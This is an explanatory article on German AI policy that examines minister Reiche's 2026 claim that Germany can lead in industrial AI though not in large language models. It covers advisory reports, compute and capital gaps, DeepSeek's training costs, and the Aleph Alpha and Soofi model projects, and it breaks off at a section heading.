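# The German economy minister's claim that Germany will not win the race in large language models but can lead in industrial AI

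## What Reiche said and the advice behind it

Germany has the largest economy in Europe, and much of it depends on manufacturing, including cars, machine tools, chemicals and electrical equipment. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from American companies, and their strongest challengers are Chinese. On 10 August 2026 Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, told the news agency dpa that Germany would probably not win the race in large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But she saw very good conditions for Germany to take a leading role in industrial AI, which people use to design, build, run and maintain machines, factories and products.

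Reiche's remark was a few sentences long, but advisers to her ministry had been working on the position behind it since the autumn of 2025. The remark also raises a question for German industry, which has to find out in practice whether a country can lead in industrial AI while its companies get their language models from abroad.

### The wording

In the German text of dpa's report, *Reiche sieht Potenzial für KI in der deutschen Industrie*, Reiche first said "Das Rennen um große Sprachmodelle werden wir wahrscheinlich nicht gewinnen" (we will probably not win the race for large language models). She then said Germany has "sehr gute Voraussetzungen" (very good conditions) to play "eine führende Rolle" (a leading role) internationally in industrial AI.

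Reiche set a lower bar for industrial AI than for language models. She said Germany would not win the race in language models but could take a leading role in industrial AI, which several countries can hold at once. She spoke of "Voraussetzungen" (prerequisites) for that role, so she did not claim that Germany already leads.

She gave four reasons for her confidence, the main one being data. She said Europe and Germany are among the strongest places in the world for industrial data from highly complex production processes. She tied this to "Fertigungstiefe", or depth of manufacturing, the share of a product that a company makes itself instead of buying in. The more steps a company does in-house, the more of the process its own machines can record. Reiche called this depth, and the data that come with it, a real competitive advantage, but she said the opportunity depends on whether companies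 manage to create new value from data that are often unstructured.

She gave less support for her other three reasons. The first was the EU AI Act, a regulation that sets duties according to the risk of an AI use. dpa paraphrased her here without explaining how the Act helps, and the expert commission at her own ministry had counted it among the rules that in places cause disproportionate effort. She also said that Klaus Müller, head of the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), had signalled his support to her. The agency regulates energy, telecoms and post and has a central role in supervising the AI Act in Germany. She passed on an assurance that it is doing all it can, but named no specific measure. Finally, she said that companies want to use the opportunity.

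The English version, *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026), includes the data and the AI Act from this list but omits Müller and the companies. It also describes the depth of manufacturing as a European strength, while the German sentence doesn't attribute it to any country or region.

### Language models, industrial AI and what "winning" means

The news agency dpa added its own explanation between Reiche's quotations. It wrote that large language models are meant to understand human language and to answer questions or carry out tasks, whereas industrial AI is meant to let machines work more independently. Reiche described industrial AI only as the area where machines, factories and production become more intelligent, and she did not say how the two technologies relate.

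A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. Developers train it on very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs are a type of foundation model, which is a large model that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many purposes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time.

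Some developers keep their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, to themselves and sell access over the internet. Others, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published theirs, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre can keep using it whatever the developer later decides about prices or access.

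Bitkom's *Industrial AI* (2025), a paper from the German digital industry's trade association, defines industrial AI as the targeted use of AI along the industrial value chain. This definition depends on where people use AI, not how the AI works, so an LLM that helps a technician search a machine's maintenance records is industrial AI too. LLMs and industrial AI therefore overlap more than dpa's explanation suggests, and falling behind in LLMs may also hurt a country's factories.

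How much Reiche conceded depends on what winning means. If it means owning the best model in the world, few people would dispute her forecast. A lower bar is owning a competitive model, which may trail the frontier as long as companies and public authorities can use it in place of an American or Chinese one. Reiche left open whether Germany, or Europe as a whole, should still try for that. Winning could also mean earning the most money from the technology, and whoever does that need not have trained the model.

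Her optimism about industry rests on this last sense. *Siemens*, an article in the trade magazine Industriemagazin, explains the reasoning. It argues that as foundation models become interchangeable, value moves to the companies that can pick the right model for a task, connect it with their own data and build it reliably into a production process. Its example is Siemens, which works with several models and can treat them as replaceable components. This expectation depends on the models becoming interchangeable. If one or two developers keep a clear lead, they could charge more and keep much of the profit.

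### Who is responsible for AI in the German government

Reiche belongs to the Christian Democrats (CDU) and has headed the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy since May 2025. Before that she ran the energy company Westenergie. She is only partly responsible for AI. Vivien Timmler, in *Gestern Spielzeug, heute Machtinstrument*, an article for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, described a press conference on AI in April 2026 at which Reiche left the journalists' technical questions to the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also of the CDU. Timmler got the impression that Reiche is not very familiar with the subject, and according to the article's introduction, someone else is responsible for it.

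Wildberger's ministry for digital transformation and government modernisation issued the government's data centre strategy in 2026. When American AI companies called for a slowdown in AI research that September, the ministry pointed to Germany's newly founded national AI security institute, as Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026) reported.

A third minister, Dorothee Bär, is responsible for research policy. Her ministry published the High-Tech Agenda in 2025, which names AI as one of six fields in which Germany seeks a leading role, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation 2026* (2026). The agenda covers AI as a whole, while the AI Roadmap that followed is narrower and closer to what Reiche told dpa. By 2030, the roadmap aims for AI to generate ten per cent of German economic output and for Germany to become a leading provider of industrial AI and robotics,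 according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026), an expert network whose steering committee the research ministry appoints. The roadmap has 25 milestones and 27 packages of measures, including a very large AI data centre and AI systems for particular fields of expertise. When the network's steering committee discussed it with Bär on 22 June 2026, members also named the expansion of "Frontier Labs" as a factor for success, so at least some of the government's advisers had not given up on frontier AI.

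Reiche's ministry hosts both the commission that advised the government to turn away from the race for ever larger AI models and an industry network called Plattform Industrie 4.0.

### The commission and its eighteenth recommendation

The 2025 coalition agreement between the CDU, its Bavarian sister party CSU and the Social Democrats devoted one sentence to an expert commission on competition and artificial intelligence at the economy ministry. The commission was to make concrete recommendations for a competitive German and European AI economy and for Europe's technological sovereignty, with particular attention to competition law. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz spelled out its recommendations in *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026). Rupprecht Podszun, a professor of competition law in Düsseldorf and one of its three co-chairs, recalls in the introduction that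 the co-chairs first asked whether Germany needed another commission. A parliamentary inquiry had already produced some 800 pages on AI in 2020. They decided to cut the commission's term from a year to six months and to agree on recommendations at each 150-minute meeting.

The ministry appointed fifteen people. Podszun's co-chairs were Rolf Schumann, co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group behind Lidl, and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford University, who also runs Sage AI Labs. Senior managers came from Deutsche Telekom, SAP and Siemens. Claudia Nemat sits on the supervisory board of the engineering group ABB. Verena Pausder chairs the German start-up association, and Johannes Reck and Richard Socher run the internet companies GetYourGuide and you.com. The academics were Ariel Ezrachi and Axel Metzger, both lawyers, and Björn Ommer, an AI researcher in Munich.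 Ina Schlie of the investor network encourageventures and Jens Wiese of Leitmotif were the other members.

Several of these people work for companies that sell software, automation or computing capacity to industry and stand to gain from a policy that puts industrial AI first. Podszun writes that members served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and that he saw nothing improper or hidden where interests overlapped. That is one co-chair's perception, but the academics and founders adopted the same text.

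The commission as a whole adopted the report's seven principles and twenty recommendations, but noted that they do not necessarily match each member's opinion. Podszun wrote the long commentary on them with three researchers from his university, Sefqan Bendes, Maximilian Brand and Sebastian Steinert, and he, not the commission, is responsible for it. Each signed essay or statement reflects only the views of the person who signed it.

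Recommendation 18 carries the title "Leapfrogging statt Nachlaufen", roughly "leapfrogging instead of running behind". It belongs to the chapter on transfer, the path from research into business, which was on the agenda on 26 February 2026. Ommer, Pausder and Schlie gave the members' opening contributions that day, and Reiche was one of the outside speakers. The commission advised the government to direct AI funding to fields where Germany is strong and can set itself apart. It spelled out what this means: turning away from the scaling race, the contest to build ever larger models with ever more energy and capital, in which Germany has structural disadvantages and foreign competitors have pulled far ahead. In its place the commission named three fields, which the commentary explains:

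- **Efficient algorithms.** These are methods that get the same or better performance out of less computing power, energy and memory. The commentary's example is DeepSeek, which by the published figures spent only 5.6 million US dollars on training and matched the ChatGPT and Claude models of the time in benchmarks, at less than a twelfth of their training cost.
- **Multimodal AI with domain knowledge.** A multimodal system processes several kinds of data together, for instance text, images, sound and the geometry of a design drawing. Domain knowledge is specialised knowledge of one trade or process, and it usually sits scattered across just such different records.
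- **Application layers with proprietary data.** An application layer sits on top of a foundation model and fits it to one business process. Developers can give the model a company's knowledge to look things up in, train it further on that knowledge, or build agents, programs in which the model carries out several steps by itself.

The DeepSeek example does not support the argument well. The 5.6 million dollars covered only the final training run, not the research before it. DeepSeek also used its efficiency to compete in language models, the contest that Podszun and his co-authors want Germany to skip. The case could equally suggest that a latecomer with good ideas can still get close to the front. Application layers raise a different difficulty, because somebody has to supply the foundation model they run on. The commission addressed this dependence in recommendation 12, which called on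 the government to rely less on dominant companies and named AI models alongside software and cloud services. Apart from support for open-source software, the commission did not explain how Germany can do this while staying out of the race.

The sentence closest to Reiche's forecast is in the commentary, where Podszun and his co-authors write that Germany's goal cannot be to develop the next large language model, since it would only be chasing the strong American companies. They say Germany should skip this stage and go straight to the next source of value, above all the combination of AI with industrial domain knowledge. Members adopted the advice to leave the scaling race, but not the blunter sentence about language models.

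"Leapfrogging" also covers two different strategies. Rafael Laguna de la Vera, who heads Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation and spoke at the first meeting, wants the country to concentrate on inventing new model and hardware architectures to succeed today's. The commentary puts more weight on using AI in industry, which can begin with existing models, whereas research into new architectures could fail completely. In August Reiche spoke only of industry. Thrun's closing essay reads almost like a warning against stopping there. He asks Germany to reject the comfortable story that its role is mainly to improve what others invent, and he refuses to choose between industrial excellence and disruptive innovation.

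### From the report to the August statement

Podszun and Schumann handed the report to Reiche and Wildberger in Berlin on 28 April 2026 (Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, *Final meeting of the expert commission on AI and competition*, 2026). In her foreword, Reiche called the recommendations a mandate to act. She wrote about infrastructure, access to data, start-ups and lighter regulation, but did not mention language models or industrial AI.

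The idea that Germany could lead in industrial AI was already circulating before the commission's handover, so Reiche's August position can't be traced to the commission alone. Bitkom had asked in November 2025 what Germany needed in order to take a leading role in industrial AI. Eight days before the handover, in a speech for the digital ministry at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, the speaker said that AI allows Germany to skip stages of development (Bundesregierung, 2026). The commission added the explicit advice to leave the scaling race. Reiche then turned its advice on where the state should put its money into a prediction of who will win.

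On 3 July 2026 Reiche relaunched the Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of companies, associations and research institutes for digital manufacturing, with AI as its priority. Its new steering group consists of seventeen industrial companies, along with research institutes and associations. Members include Siemens, the machine builder Trumpf, SAP, Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large applied research organisation. According to the official report on the event, *Reiche* (2026), the goal is to have AI applications across the whole of industry by 2030. The report also says Reiche declared that Germany is on its way to becoming an industrial AI champion, a much bolder claim than her statement five weeks later that it had "very good conditions".

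The steering group intended to finish a work plan for an "ecosystem" of industrial AI by September. By early December 2026 neither the ministry nor the platform appears to have published one. By October the economy and research ministries had signed a letter of intent with Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI computing, to develop models for physical AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world, for example in robots. One of the first steps in industrial AI therefore also involves an American supplier. According to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesregierung unterzeichnet Absichtserklärung mit Nvidia*, the partners want to build specialised open models using German industrial data and engineering, with the Plattform Industrie 4.0 as the central strategy network.

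### Reactions and later remarks

The August statement drew little reaction. Newspapers carried the dpa text, which the Stuttgarter Zeitung published as *Reiche sieht Potenzial für KI in der deutschen Industrie* (2026) at 6:09 that morning. No party, business association or AI company seems to have responded to it directly.

Reiche repeated the claim more confidently in the autumn. On 9 November 2026 she said, as inSüdthüringen reported, that the first wave of AI changed how people process information and the next will change how they produce. This suggests that language models belong to a phase that is already passing, and that Germany has waited for the race that suits it rather than lost one. That view is attractive but doubtful, because the models of the first wave keep improving and companies are building them into the products of the second. On the same occasion Reiche called computing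 power the decisive factor for a business location in our time, which implies that Germany cannot leave the costly side of AI entirely to others.

In a press release on 24 November, the day of her ministry's conference in Berlin, Reiche again pointed to German industry's knowledge and production data, which she said others can hardly copy. The task now, she said in the release, which CNA quoted, is to spread the technology across the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized, often family-owned companies. Her state secretary Frank Wetzel told the conference that Germany and Europe are still behind at half-time in the worldwide AI race, and that AI must now move from the data centre to the factory floor. According to WNOZ's *Industrie drängt auf Tempo bei Reformen*, he also promised the world's first industrial AI ecosystem by 2030.

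Nobody at the conference seems to have disputed that industrial AI is an opportunity, but speakers disagreed over what it requires. Peter Leibinger, president of the industry federation BDI, said that technology alone is not enough and asked for a better investment climate and faster reforms. He said companies would gain trust and invest again if the government put half of the 33 measures it announced in July into practice by the state election in North Rhine-Westphalia at the end of April. Jürgen Kerner, deputy chair of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, said companies should invest boldly in new technology instead of relying on cost cuts, while politicians should provide a dependable framework of funding and rules.

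## Why Germany is behind in large language models

Reiche gave dpa no reason for her forecast about language models. People usually attribute the gap to money. Building a frontier model also takes computing power, electricity, training text and people who know how to do it. Germany has plenty of good researchers but very little computing power by American standards.

### How developers make a model and what they pay for

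Developers begin with pre-training. The model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a program adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that it predicts the next token a little better. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Most of the money goes on the chips and the electricity to run them, but developers also pay people to collect and filter the text.

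A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, people write sample answers and rate the model's answers. Developers also give the model tasks with checkable results, such as a maths problem or a program that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. At this stage, developers spend money on experts who write and grade tasks, and again on chips, because generating so many attempts takes a lot of computing.

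Running the finished model for users is called inference. Every answer uses some compute, so spending on inference grows with the number of users, but so does the income, which a successful developer can put into its next model. Developers also spend money on research. They test many designs on smaller models before a large training run, and many of these experiments lead nowhere. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks the resources behind AI, lists research as a separate use of compute from training and inference in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

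Pre-training follows a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the calculation includes only the parameters active for each token.

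One can also estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer has 1,024 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40 per cent of that speed. Sixty days are about 5.2 million seconds:

1,024 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is enough, by the rule of thumb, to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about five trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 240 times as many. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

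Some leading models need less computation to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released this year, so the strongest ones, Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

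### Computing power

In August 2026 Deutschlandfunk cited Epoch AI figures that put 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 5 per cent in Europe. Epoch AI dates the American and Chinese shares to May 2025, more than a year earlier. The study behind them, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), describes the role of Germany, once among the leading countries in conventional supercomputing, as marginal.

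A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and production data, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share looks lower than in the earlier estimate only because the method is different and the period longer. According to the yearly figures passed on by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the American share of new compute rose from 60–63 per cent in 2022–2024 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

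A German company can rent chips in Virginia or Texas, but ownership of chips is about as concentrated as their location. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of them also develop models, so a German newcomer would often be renting from its competitors.

Germany's publicly documented large data centres had computing performance equal to about 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, according to *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2026* (2026). This is the annual report to the government by the Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation (EFI), a commission of six economics and management professors. The same data show the equivalent of roughly 1.4 million H100s in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong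 research but few models*. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's large data centres, and EFI advises using them to compare countries rather than as an inventory.

EFI puts the Jupiter installation in Jülich at about 24,000 H100 equivalents, so one public supercomputer probably makes up most of the German total. The table shows what 26,000 H100 equivalents could do together in a single training run, again at 40 per cent of their speed. It includes DeepSeek's V3, which the company said cost 5.6 million dollars to train.

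| Training run | Operations | Time on 1,024 chips | Time on 26,000 H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2 × 10²⁴ | 60 days | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 months | 4 days |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 8 years | 4 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 39 years | 18 months |

Germany could in theory already train a model of nearly frontier size, but this would require four months of exclusive use of the Jülich machine, which nobody could get. That time would cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the computing needed to serve users afterwards. Most German AI compute is also publicly owned, and EU state aid rules allow companies to use it only for pre-competitive work.

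Private companies are adding capacity. EFI mentions Deutsche Telekom's data centre, the Industrial AI Cloud in Munich, with an estimated 20,000 H100 equivalents, and one from Schwarz Digits with up to 100,000 chips. The government's data centre strategy aims to quadruple AI capacity by 2030, as taz's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung* reported. Global capacity has been growing much faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The amount of new capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If this continues for even two more years, Germany could meet its target and still have a smaller share of global capacity than it has now.

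EFI wants much more capacity for the EU, 10 to 15 per cent of the world total within five years. At the world capacity Stanford measured, that would already be 1.7 to 2.6 million H100 equivalents. The EU's five planned "AI gigafactories", with about 100,000 each, would supply half a million. EFI is also sceptical about the gigafactories. American data centres have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to use their capacity, whereas many customers of a European gigafactory would have little experience with AI and would need software and advice along with the chips.

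### Capital

Goldman Sachs expected the five large American technology companies to spend about 764 billion dollars in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, and their Chinese counterparts 102 billion, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation on a financial news site. Epoch AI's estimate of AI capital spending is on a similar scale, at close to a trillion dollars a year. In Germany, about 12 billion euros went into large data-centre projects in 2025, a figure Reiche presented as encouraging in her foreword to the report by Podszun and colleagues. The American figure is more than fifty times as large, but the comparison is rough because the years differ and the American companies also build abroad.

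These companies pay for much of their building from existing businesses such as advertising and cloud services, while start-ups depend on investors. EFI found that EU investors put 13.1 billion dollars of venture capital into AI in 2025, compared with 119.8 billion from the United States and 19.4 billion from the United Kingdom. It names several likely reasons, including fragmented capital markets, strict investment rules for insurers, and pension systems that use current contributions to pay current pensions, which leaves little capital to invest. Robin Rombach, chief executive of Black Forest Labs, a German company known for its image generator, told Deutschlandfunk that the company has an American office partly because it can raise money more easily there.

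The German state budgeted around five billion euros for its national AI strategy between 2018 and 2025 but had used only 2.8 billion for specific projects by the end of 2024.

Estimates of what catching up would cost vary widely. Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, mentions a figure of roughly 800 billion euros over three years for a European frontier model and compares the idea to her own dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. The Center for European Policy Analysis estimated that European sovereignty in cloud computing and AI together would cost close to 600 billion dollars over ten years, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. The two sums cover different things, but both are closer to the cost of an industry that can keep producing models, with the data centres to serve them, than to the cost of one model.

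### Electricity

The competition and AI commission called high energy costs the central problem in running data centres in Germany (Podszun et al.). EFI also describes German electricity as expensive by international standards and estimates that power can make up around half of a data centre's operating costs. France and the Nordic countries have cheaper, low-carbon electricity.

Operating costs exclude the purchase of the chips, however, which is a larger expense in training. In the example above, 1,024 chips drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, would use about two million kilowatt-hours in sixty days. If a German operator paid ten cents more per kilowatt-hour than a competitor abroad, the run would cost about 200,000 euros more. Renting the same chips at two dollars an hour would cost almost three million dollars. The higher electricity price therefore makes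 a German training run several per cent more expensive, a disadvantage that hardly decides who builds the best model. It matters more for inference, where operators compete on price year after year.

The wait for a grid connection is probably the bigger handicap. EFI reports that a connection can take up to seven years in Germany, and capacity is especially scarce around Frankfurt and Berlin, where many operators want to build. Complicated building and environmental permits add to the delay. Seven years is a long time in a field where the largest training runs have been growing fivefold every year.

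### Data

American developers typically train on text from the public internet and accept the risk of lawsuits. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what developers may do with personal data, which web pages very often contain. EFI reports that developers aren't sure whether, and how far, they may train on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Such legal worries delayed some German research models by months, and their makers then released them for research only, so companies couldn't use them commercially.

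EFI finds it almost absurd that American companies sell models in Europe that they trained without following GDPR rules. It wants to reverse the principle for generative AI, so that developers may use data unless they misuse it. The European Commission proposed exceptions in November 2025, but Niko Härting, a lawyer EFI quotes, expects advisers to keep telling companies that it is safest to avoid specially protected personal data altogether.

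The GDPR does not fully explain why Germany is behind, because it also applies in France, where Mistral released Mistral Large 3, a model with up to 675 billion parameters, in December 2025. The publicly funded German model Teuken-7B has seven billion. European data law slows developers down and costs them legal fees, but a European company with enough money and compute can evidently still train a large model.

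### Strong research, few models

Germany is good at AI research. EFI found that its researchers published 14,415 papers on AI in 2024, more than those of any other EU country and the fifth most in the world. The EU as a whole published clearly more than the United States. German researchers also work on generative AI, which made up 13.4 per cent of their AI papers, compared with 16.9 per cent in the United States and 8.7 per cent in China.

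Germany's position is weaker the closer AI work gets to the market. It trails the United States, China, Japan and South Korea in international patent applications for AI. Between 2023 and 2025, German developers produced nine of the models that Epoch AI classes as notable, and French developers produced eleven. The Decoder puts the American total at 250. This count includes many kinds of AI besides language models. Most of the German models came from research institutions, often working with American partners, as the Technical University of Berlin did with Google. The companies on the list were DeepL, deepset and Bosch. The gap is even wider for language models alone, where Keynes counts one European model among the top 64.

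Much of the value of German AI research goes to other countries. About nine in ten patents that cite a German AI publication come from applicants based outside Germany. The share tends to be even higher for British and French publications, so country size is part of the reason, but EFI doubts that it explains the whole difference from the United States.

Skilled people also leave Germany. Katharina Morik, who co-founded the Lamarr Institute for AI in Dortmund, complained in DW's *German AI on the cutting edge, but commercially at a loss* (2025) that Germany trains brilliant people and then offers them only temporary contracts. She also said that German companies didn't want to pay for the services of RapidMiner, a data analysis program from the Technical University of Dortmund, and that the firm grew in the United States, where its owners eventually sold it. Tax law makes it harder for start-ups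 to use shares to keep staff. Employees have to pay tax on their shares when they change jobs or after holding them for fifteen years, even if they haven't sold any.

Better contracts and tax rules would help, but researchers also go where they can run large experiments. A doctoral student who wants to work on frontier models needs an employer that trains such models. The Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha tried to become one before it turned to customised applications, and no other German company has taken its place.

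### What DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars bought

DeepSeek is the best-known argument that a competitive language model can be built on a small budget. According to Heffernan, its model R1 came within five points of the best American models in February 2025 on Arena, a ranking in which users compare anonymous answers. R1 builds on V3, which cost 5.576 million dollars to train, according to the company's technical report.

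DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of two dollars an hour. It covers V3's pre-training, further training to handle longer texts, and post-training. As DeepSeek itself pointed out, it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the extra training for R1 and the cost of running either model for users. Buying the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would have cost about 60 million dollars, assuming a price of 30,000 dollars each, which is more than ten times DeepSeek's figure.

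The number is believable for what it covers. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Chips with a nominal speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second could do that in 2.788 million chip-hours by running at about a third of that speed.

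Cheap training helps a latecomer reach a level that others have already reached. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters because its developers selected the training data carefully. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

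But the leaders benefit from the same methods, particularly when the inventor publishes them, as DeepSeek did. If a new technique cuts the compute needed for a given result to a tenth, a company with sixteen times as much compute as its rival still has sixteen times as much, and it can use what it saves to train a better model. Leading companies can also be efficient themselves. According to its statement about its training runs, Anthropic reached the frontier with models that mostly used a fifth of Grok 4's compute or less.

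Heffernan summarises an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would by itself mean a lead of about thirteen months over China. Chinese developers make up roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation takes little compute, but it only works while somebody else has a stronger model, so it is better suited to staying close behind the leader than to overtaking it.

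The computers documented in Germany could repeat the training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about four days, so a lack of chips can't be the reason no German company produced a comparable model in 2024. DeepSeek had a team that had already done the failed experiments and an owner willing to pay for them. Germany had the research talent, but no company with such a team and owner.

### The frontier in December 2026

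American companies, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, have the most capable models. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

The strongest open-weight models come from China, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM series. The Institute for Progress estimates that China is about six and a half months behind the United States overall, and the best open-weight models trail by roughly as much. The gap varies by task. In March 2026 the top Chinese model was only 2.7 per cent behind on Arena, but American and British testers later found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cybersecurity. A weaker model can still be useful or dangerous. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 worked out by itself how to break into six versions of Firefox,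 at a cost of about 1,000 dollars each.

A model half a year behind the frontier is good enough for many purposes, which changes what Germany might sensibly aim for. EFI's *Report on Research, Innovation and Technological Performance in Germany* (2026) recommends that the government help fund a private European collaboration to develop an open-source foundation model, with the EU and its member states as long-term customers. It also recommends supporting research that could lead to the next fundamental breakthrough. The competition and AI commission reported two months later and made no such proposal for a model. Chancellor Friedrich Merz appears to be closer to EFI. According to taz, he said at the government's digital summit that his government also wants to develop European frontier models. The experts taz consulted advised against a race with the United States and China.

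## What German and European language model projects have achieved

German developers presented two new language models in 2026, Soofi S and Kolibri-1. Both are small compared with frontier models. A consortium funded by Reiche's ministry built Soofi S. Kolibri-1 comes from Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that had stopped competing in large language models two years earlier.

### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019 and set out to compete with OpenAI. They wanted to offer European governments and companies language models they could run on their own computers. The largest of the company's early Luminous models had 70 billion parameters. In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million of funding from backers including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group. Much of it consisted of research grants and promised orders, so the company had far less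 than that to spend freely on training.

Aleph Alpha's next models, Pharia-1, were about a tenth of the size of its largest Luminous model. The Decoder reported that, according to the company, they performed about as well as other open models with seven to eight billion parameters. In September 2024 Andrulis gave up competing in language models, arguing that a European language model alone was not enough of a business. The company turned to software that helps authorities and companies introduce AI.

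The accounts support Andrulis. Aleph Alpha had revenue of less than one million euros in 2023, according to Marchandon (2026), in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. But the Canadian company Cohere, which also sells models that customers can run themselves and also trails the leading developers, reported 240 million dollars in annual recurring revenue for 2025. Businesses were therefore willing to pay for models that weren't the best in the world, and Aleph Alpha's trouble was partly that it sold to few of them.

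Andrulis stepped down as Aleph Alpha's chief executive in 2025 and left the company in early 2026. In April, Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced a merger valuing the combined business at around 20 billion dollars. The Schwarz Group committed 500 million euros in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). The companies signed the final agreement on 16 September, subject to regulators' approval. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the new company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The Heidelberg site will focus on research. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, predicted that the merger would create a global AI champion, but *Aleph Alpha*, an agency report published by cash.ch, describes it as a de facto takeover by Cohere.

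Meanwhile Aleph Alpha had gone back to building models. On 3 October 2026 it released Kolibri-1, a German and English model that anyone may download and use commercially under the Apache 2.0 licence. Gerke (2026) reports in *Ein Sprachmodell für lange Texte* that the company trained it from scratch on 20 trillion tokens. Kolibri-1 has 78.1 billion parameters but uses only about 3.5 billion of them for each token. All of them still have to fit in memory, and the published file is nearly 79 gigabytes, so a customer needs a server to run it. Scheer, the chief executive, said the model shows that Germany has the talent to develop competitive AI models. That is fair for small models, but Aleph Alpha hasn't tried to match the largest ones.

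### Soofi S

Soofi stands for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models. The German AI association, KI Bundesverband, coordinates the consortium, whose members include two Fraunhofer institutes, the research centre DFKI, several universities, and the start-ups ellamind and Merantix Momentum. Reiche's ministry contributed around 20 million euros according to Ermisch's *AI made in Germany* (2026), or about 25 million according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026).

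The project originally aimed for a model with around 100 billion parameters, according to Deutsche Telekom's *European sovereignty* (2025), but the first model has 31.6 billion. Telekom also planned to reserve more than 1,000 chips for the project in Munich from March 2026. Ermisch writes that the developers used up to 1,024 chips for the first model, but their own paper, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), gives a maximum of 512 Nvidia B200s. The higher number is probably how many chips Telekom had reserved.

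The training run lasted from 24 March to 13 May 2026 and took about 253,000 chip-hours, which would cost about 1.3 million dollars at an assumed rent of five dollars per chip-hour. Like DeepSeek's figure of 5.6 million dollars, this estimate excludes salaries, experiments and idle chips. Telekom valued its contract with the project in the tens of millions.

#### Design and training data

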